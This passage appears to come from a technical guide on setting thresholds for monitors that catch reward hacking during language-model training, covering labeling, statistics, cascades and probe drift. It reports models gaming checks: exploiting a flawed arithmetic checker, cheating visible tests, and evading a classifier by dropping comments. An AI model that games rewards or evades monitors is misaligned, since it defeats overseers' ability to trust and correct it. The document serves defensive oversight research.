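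Planted hacks may be easier to detect than hacks that emerge in training. When Wong and colleagues trained models against a judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge slightly less accurate, so the planted set should include copies of each hack with reassuring comments and printed test results. If the monitor can't separate even the planted hacks from honest work, the developer can stop testing at this point.

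### 4. Test for peaks and for two populations

The next step is to run a peak test on the raw outputs of an unlabeled batch and to compare how well a two-component mixture and a single skewed population fit them. If both methods find two groups in the batch but not in the honest set, the valley between the groups is a candidate threshold. If the honest set splits in the same place, the cause is probably something other than misbehavior, such as the type of task. If neither method finds a split, the developer should still collect labels, because the batch may contain misbehavior too rare to detect or with scores too close to those of honest behavior.

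The value of either result depends on the methods' error rates. The developer can measure these by resampling whole prompts from the honest set to make simulated batches, then adding planted rollouts to some batches at several plausible rates. Suppose a test finds two populations in 5% of the batches without misbehavior and 30% of the batches with it. If a second population seemed 50% likely beforehand, a positive result raises that probability to 86%, while a negative result lowers it only slightly, to 42%.

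### 5. Label rollouts across the whole score range

To cover both high and low scores, the developer can divide the score range into bins and label random rollouts from each. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that the estimates are unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people supply the labels. Bins where almost all or almost no rollouts are violations need few labels. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that this method generally estimates accuracy better than random sampling with the same number of labels.

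The people who label the rollouts should not see the scores. To calculate error rates for the whole batch, the developer must weight each bin by the number of rollouts in it. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which evaluates image classifiers, omits the weights because a very large bin would dominate the result. That is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but for a gate it would hide the main problem, since the large low-scoring bin may contain most of the misbehavior.

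### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer divides scores from 0 to 1 into ten bins and labels 30 random rollouts from each. In the graded case, the true share of misbehavior rises steadily from 2% in the lowest bin to 60% in the highest. In the jump case, it is 3% in each of the lower seven bins and 85% in each of the upper three. The table shows how many misbehaving rollouts the developer might find, with 95% intervals for the true share.

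| Score | Graded case, of 30 | Interval | Jump case, of 30 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 1 | 1–17% | 0 | 0–11% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 3 | 3–26% | 1 | 1–17% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 4 | 5–30% | 1 | 1–17% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 6 | 10–37% | 2 | 2–21% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 8 | 14–44% | 1 | 1–17% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 19–51% | 0 | 0–11% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12 | 25–58% | 1 | 1–17% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 14 | 30–64% | 26 | 70–95% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 16 | 36–70% | 25 | 66–93% |
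| 0.9–1 | 18 | 42–75% | 26 | 70–95% |

These are Wilson intervals, a type of binomial interval that works for small counts. For x misbehaving rollouts among n labels, the limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

The usual standard-error formula would give a zero-width interval for 0 out of 30, as if the developer had ruled out misbehavior.

In the graded case, the intervals for the lowest and highest bins don't overlap, so misbehavior does become more common as the score rises. But there is no clear jump between any two neighboring bins. Distinguishing a true misbehavior share of 34% from one of 41% with 80% power would take about 750 labels in each bin. Even in the top bin, 40% of the rollouts are honest. The developer can use this score to decide what to review first or to scale a penalty, but no threshold separates misbehavior from honest work.

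The steady climb could come from two distinct populations, so it doesn't prove that misbehavior is a matter of degree, but a sharp gate works badly in either case. If both populations have normal raw outputs with equal standard deviations, the log-odds of misbehavior rise linearly with the raw output, by d for each within-group standard deviation, where d is the distance between the two means in those same units. A climb from 2% to 60% raises the log-odds by 4.3, so two populations only one standard deviation apart would produce it over a range of 4.3 standard deviations.

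In the jump case, the intervals on either side of 0.7 are far apart, so a sharp gate there is reasonable if the jump also holds within tasks. The developer should repeat the binning on the raw outputs, because bins of equal width on the squashed scale can cover very different ranges of raw output. The top bin, for instance, contains everything above 2.2.

A gate placed at a clean jump can still miss most of the misbehavior. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 rollouts fall evenly across the seven lower bins and 300 fall in the upper three. About 86% of the 300 flagged rollouts, or 257, misbehave. In the lower bins, 6 of the 210 labeled rollouts misbehaved. That is only 2.9%, but across 9,700 rollouts it implies about 277 misbehaving ones. The gate therefore misses slightly more than half of the misbehavior, and training could make the missed kinds more common.

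### 6. Repeat the checks within tasks and on later checkpoints

The jump could come from a task that happens to have both high scores and many hacks. Three hundred labels are too few to fill ten bins for every task, but the developer can compare the share of hacks above and below the threshold within each task. Jiang and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each of the 239 test problems that had both kinds of rollout, then averaged them. A pooled AUROC can be misleadingly high or low. In *RH-Detect*, Qwen 3.5 Flash had a pooled AUROC of 0.962 and an average of 0.943 within sources, while GPT-5 Nano had 0.817 pooled and 0.857 within sources.

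The threshold also needs rechecking as the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful requests to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause that increase. AUROC doesn't change if harmful prompts' scores shift by the same amount.

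Re-scoring stored harmless prompts takes little compute and can detect changes in the false positive rate. A check based on the mean and standard deviation of their scores caught 92% of the large changes in the first group of updates, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the rate back to within a few percent of its target, but the stored set must be clean. When the experimenters contaminated 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% threshold allows ten prompts in the set to score above it, and the harmful prompts filled those places, which pushed the threshold up. A few unnoticed hacks in an honest reference set could raise a training gate's threshold in the same way.

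A monitor's ranking can also get worse when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the bad behavior continues, and tests refitting the probe after each model update.

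A developer should schedule checks at fixed intervals during training. Rescoring stored responses can show whether the monitor now scores the same text differently, but finding new kinds of hack requires labeling new responses.

### Using a graded score

A penalty proportional to the score avoids a sharp cutoff, but its weight determines whether a successful shortcut still earns more than an honest failure. Jiang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted a weight times the monitor's score. If a successful shortcut scores 0.9 and an honest failure scores 0.1, a weight of 1 gives them rewards of 0.1 and −0.1, so the shortcut earns more. A weight of 2 gives −0.8 and −0.2, so the honest failure earns more.

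The results roughly matched this arithmetic. In one training setup, about 81% of passing solutions cheated at a penalty weight of 0.5, about the same as with no penalty, and 30% cheated at a weight of 1. At weights of 2 and 10, between 1% and 5% of passing solutions cheated in every setup, while honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Longer training also eliminated the cheating at a weight of 1. This monitor was very accurate on this task, but a strong proportional penalty from a less accurate monitor could have the side effects that Wong and colleagues saw.

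Another option is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute decides the clear cases and a stronger judge or a person decides the rest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first work to combine probes with language models in this way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. To choose the thresholds, they started with every prompt going to Flash. They then reassigned the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts to the probe, each time choosing the end of the scale that added the least error per Flash call avoided.

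The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash alone, and cost over 10,000 times less than a language model. The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either, because the probe was sometimes right at extreme scores when Flash was wrong. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures may describe different thresholds. The error intervals were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

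A cascade needs a first monitor that is reliable at the extremes. In the graded example, the lowest bins might pass without review, but no bin is safe to flag automatically, so a second monitor must check everything from the middle upward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade whose first judge was near chance, and 92% to 100% of items went on to the stronger judge. The second judge must also make different mistakes from the first. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades could match the best language-model judge in their comparison group for less than half its cost on seven datasets, but shared errors limited any gain in accuracy. On one dataset, a cascade trailed the best judge overall by 1.4 points when its thresholds were set on the test items, and by 3.0 points when they were set on other items.

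Random audits cover the full range of monitor scores, including hacks scored near zero. They can measure misbehavior well but are too infrequent to deter it. With Wong and colleagues' rewards and a 35% solve rate, a hack earns a reward of 3.5 and an honest attempt averages 1.55. If reviewers audited 1% of rollouts and never made a mistake, the penalty for a detected hack would have to exceed 195 for honest attempts to have the higher average reward.

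### Checking the output directly

Some hacks can be detected without a monitor. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a flawed checker, which also accepted the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model didn't find this loophole until the researcher printed the wrong answer in the prompt, showed an example that copied it and made the problems longer. Honest accuracy then fell from 64% to zero in about five training steps.

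A probe on the response had an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning. The researcher then required several lines of working, hoping for a hack that looked like honest reasoning. The model learned to solve the problems instead, so the experiment couldn't test a probe on a hidden hack. The results come from a single small model with one run per setup.

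Jiang and colleagues' larger comparison shows more clearly what probes can add. A classifier that used 22 simple features of the final code and tests had an average AUROC of 0.985, against 0.987 for the best monitor that used only the activations the agent had produced while writing the code. The code classifier did better when agents could edit the tests, and the activation monitor did better when agents couldn't. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.997, about the same as the best monitor that ran the model a second time to get fresh activations (0.998). The judge that supplied most of the labels also received some of the same code features, which may have favored the code classifier.

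Direct checks also differ in how easily a model can evade them. When a classifier based on word frequencies was used as a training penalty, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 steps, largely because the model stopped writing comments, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The 22-feature classifier remained effective over the same period, with 1.2% cheating. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, a check with two rules caught all 14 known exploits and flagged one of 35 honest failures, but it missed every episode in which the agent padded its list with extra orders. A developer should use direct checks for known hacks, close the loopholes where possible, and use the monitor to look for hacks nobody has described yet.

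### Are AUROC and a cost-based threshold enough?

With enough labels, a developer could skip the distribution tests, use AUROC to choose a monitor and set the threshold by cost. Let p be the probability that a rollout with a given score misbehaves. Letting it through costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a missed hack. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

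p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed hack is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag rollouts with more than a 20% probability of being a hack. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. Moving from the first cutoff to the second raises the score threshold from about 0.35 to about 0.8 in the graded example but leaves it at 0.7 in the jump example. A real jump is therefore especially useful when the developer is unsure how bad each error is relative to the other.

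Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds in a similar way, by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1. With that weight, the type of probe they selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary prompts. With a weight of 5, those rates were 8.6% and 0.7%.

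This method is sufficient when the labels represent the rollouts the gate will be used on and the harm from each kind of error is known. The distribution tests then don't help choose the threshold, because some threshold minimizes expected harm even when the scores of good and misbehaving rollouts overlap heavily. But training often makes the labels unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of rollouts in the labeled batch misbehave, and a certain score means a 50% probability of misbehavior. In another batch where 1% misbehave and the distribution of scores within each group is the same, that score means only an 8% probability.

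When labels are scarce, unlabeled scores can help. Twenty labels are too few to show how misbehavior changes across ten score bins, but thousands of unlabeled scores may reveal a gap in the distribution, and the developer can then label examples on either side of it. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) fits a mixture to all the scores and uses a few labels to estimate how the classifier performs at every threshold. This method assumes a shape for each group's score distribution, and a wrong assumption can make a poor monitor look good. Unlabeled scores are also available at every training step, so a change in their distribution can prompt new labeling before the next scheduled check. That check is still needed when the distribution is stable, because three of Zhou and Tao's models hacked almost constantly while their median monitor score was zero.
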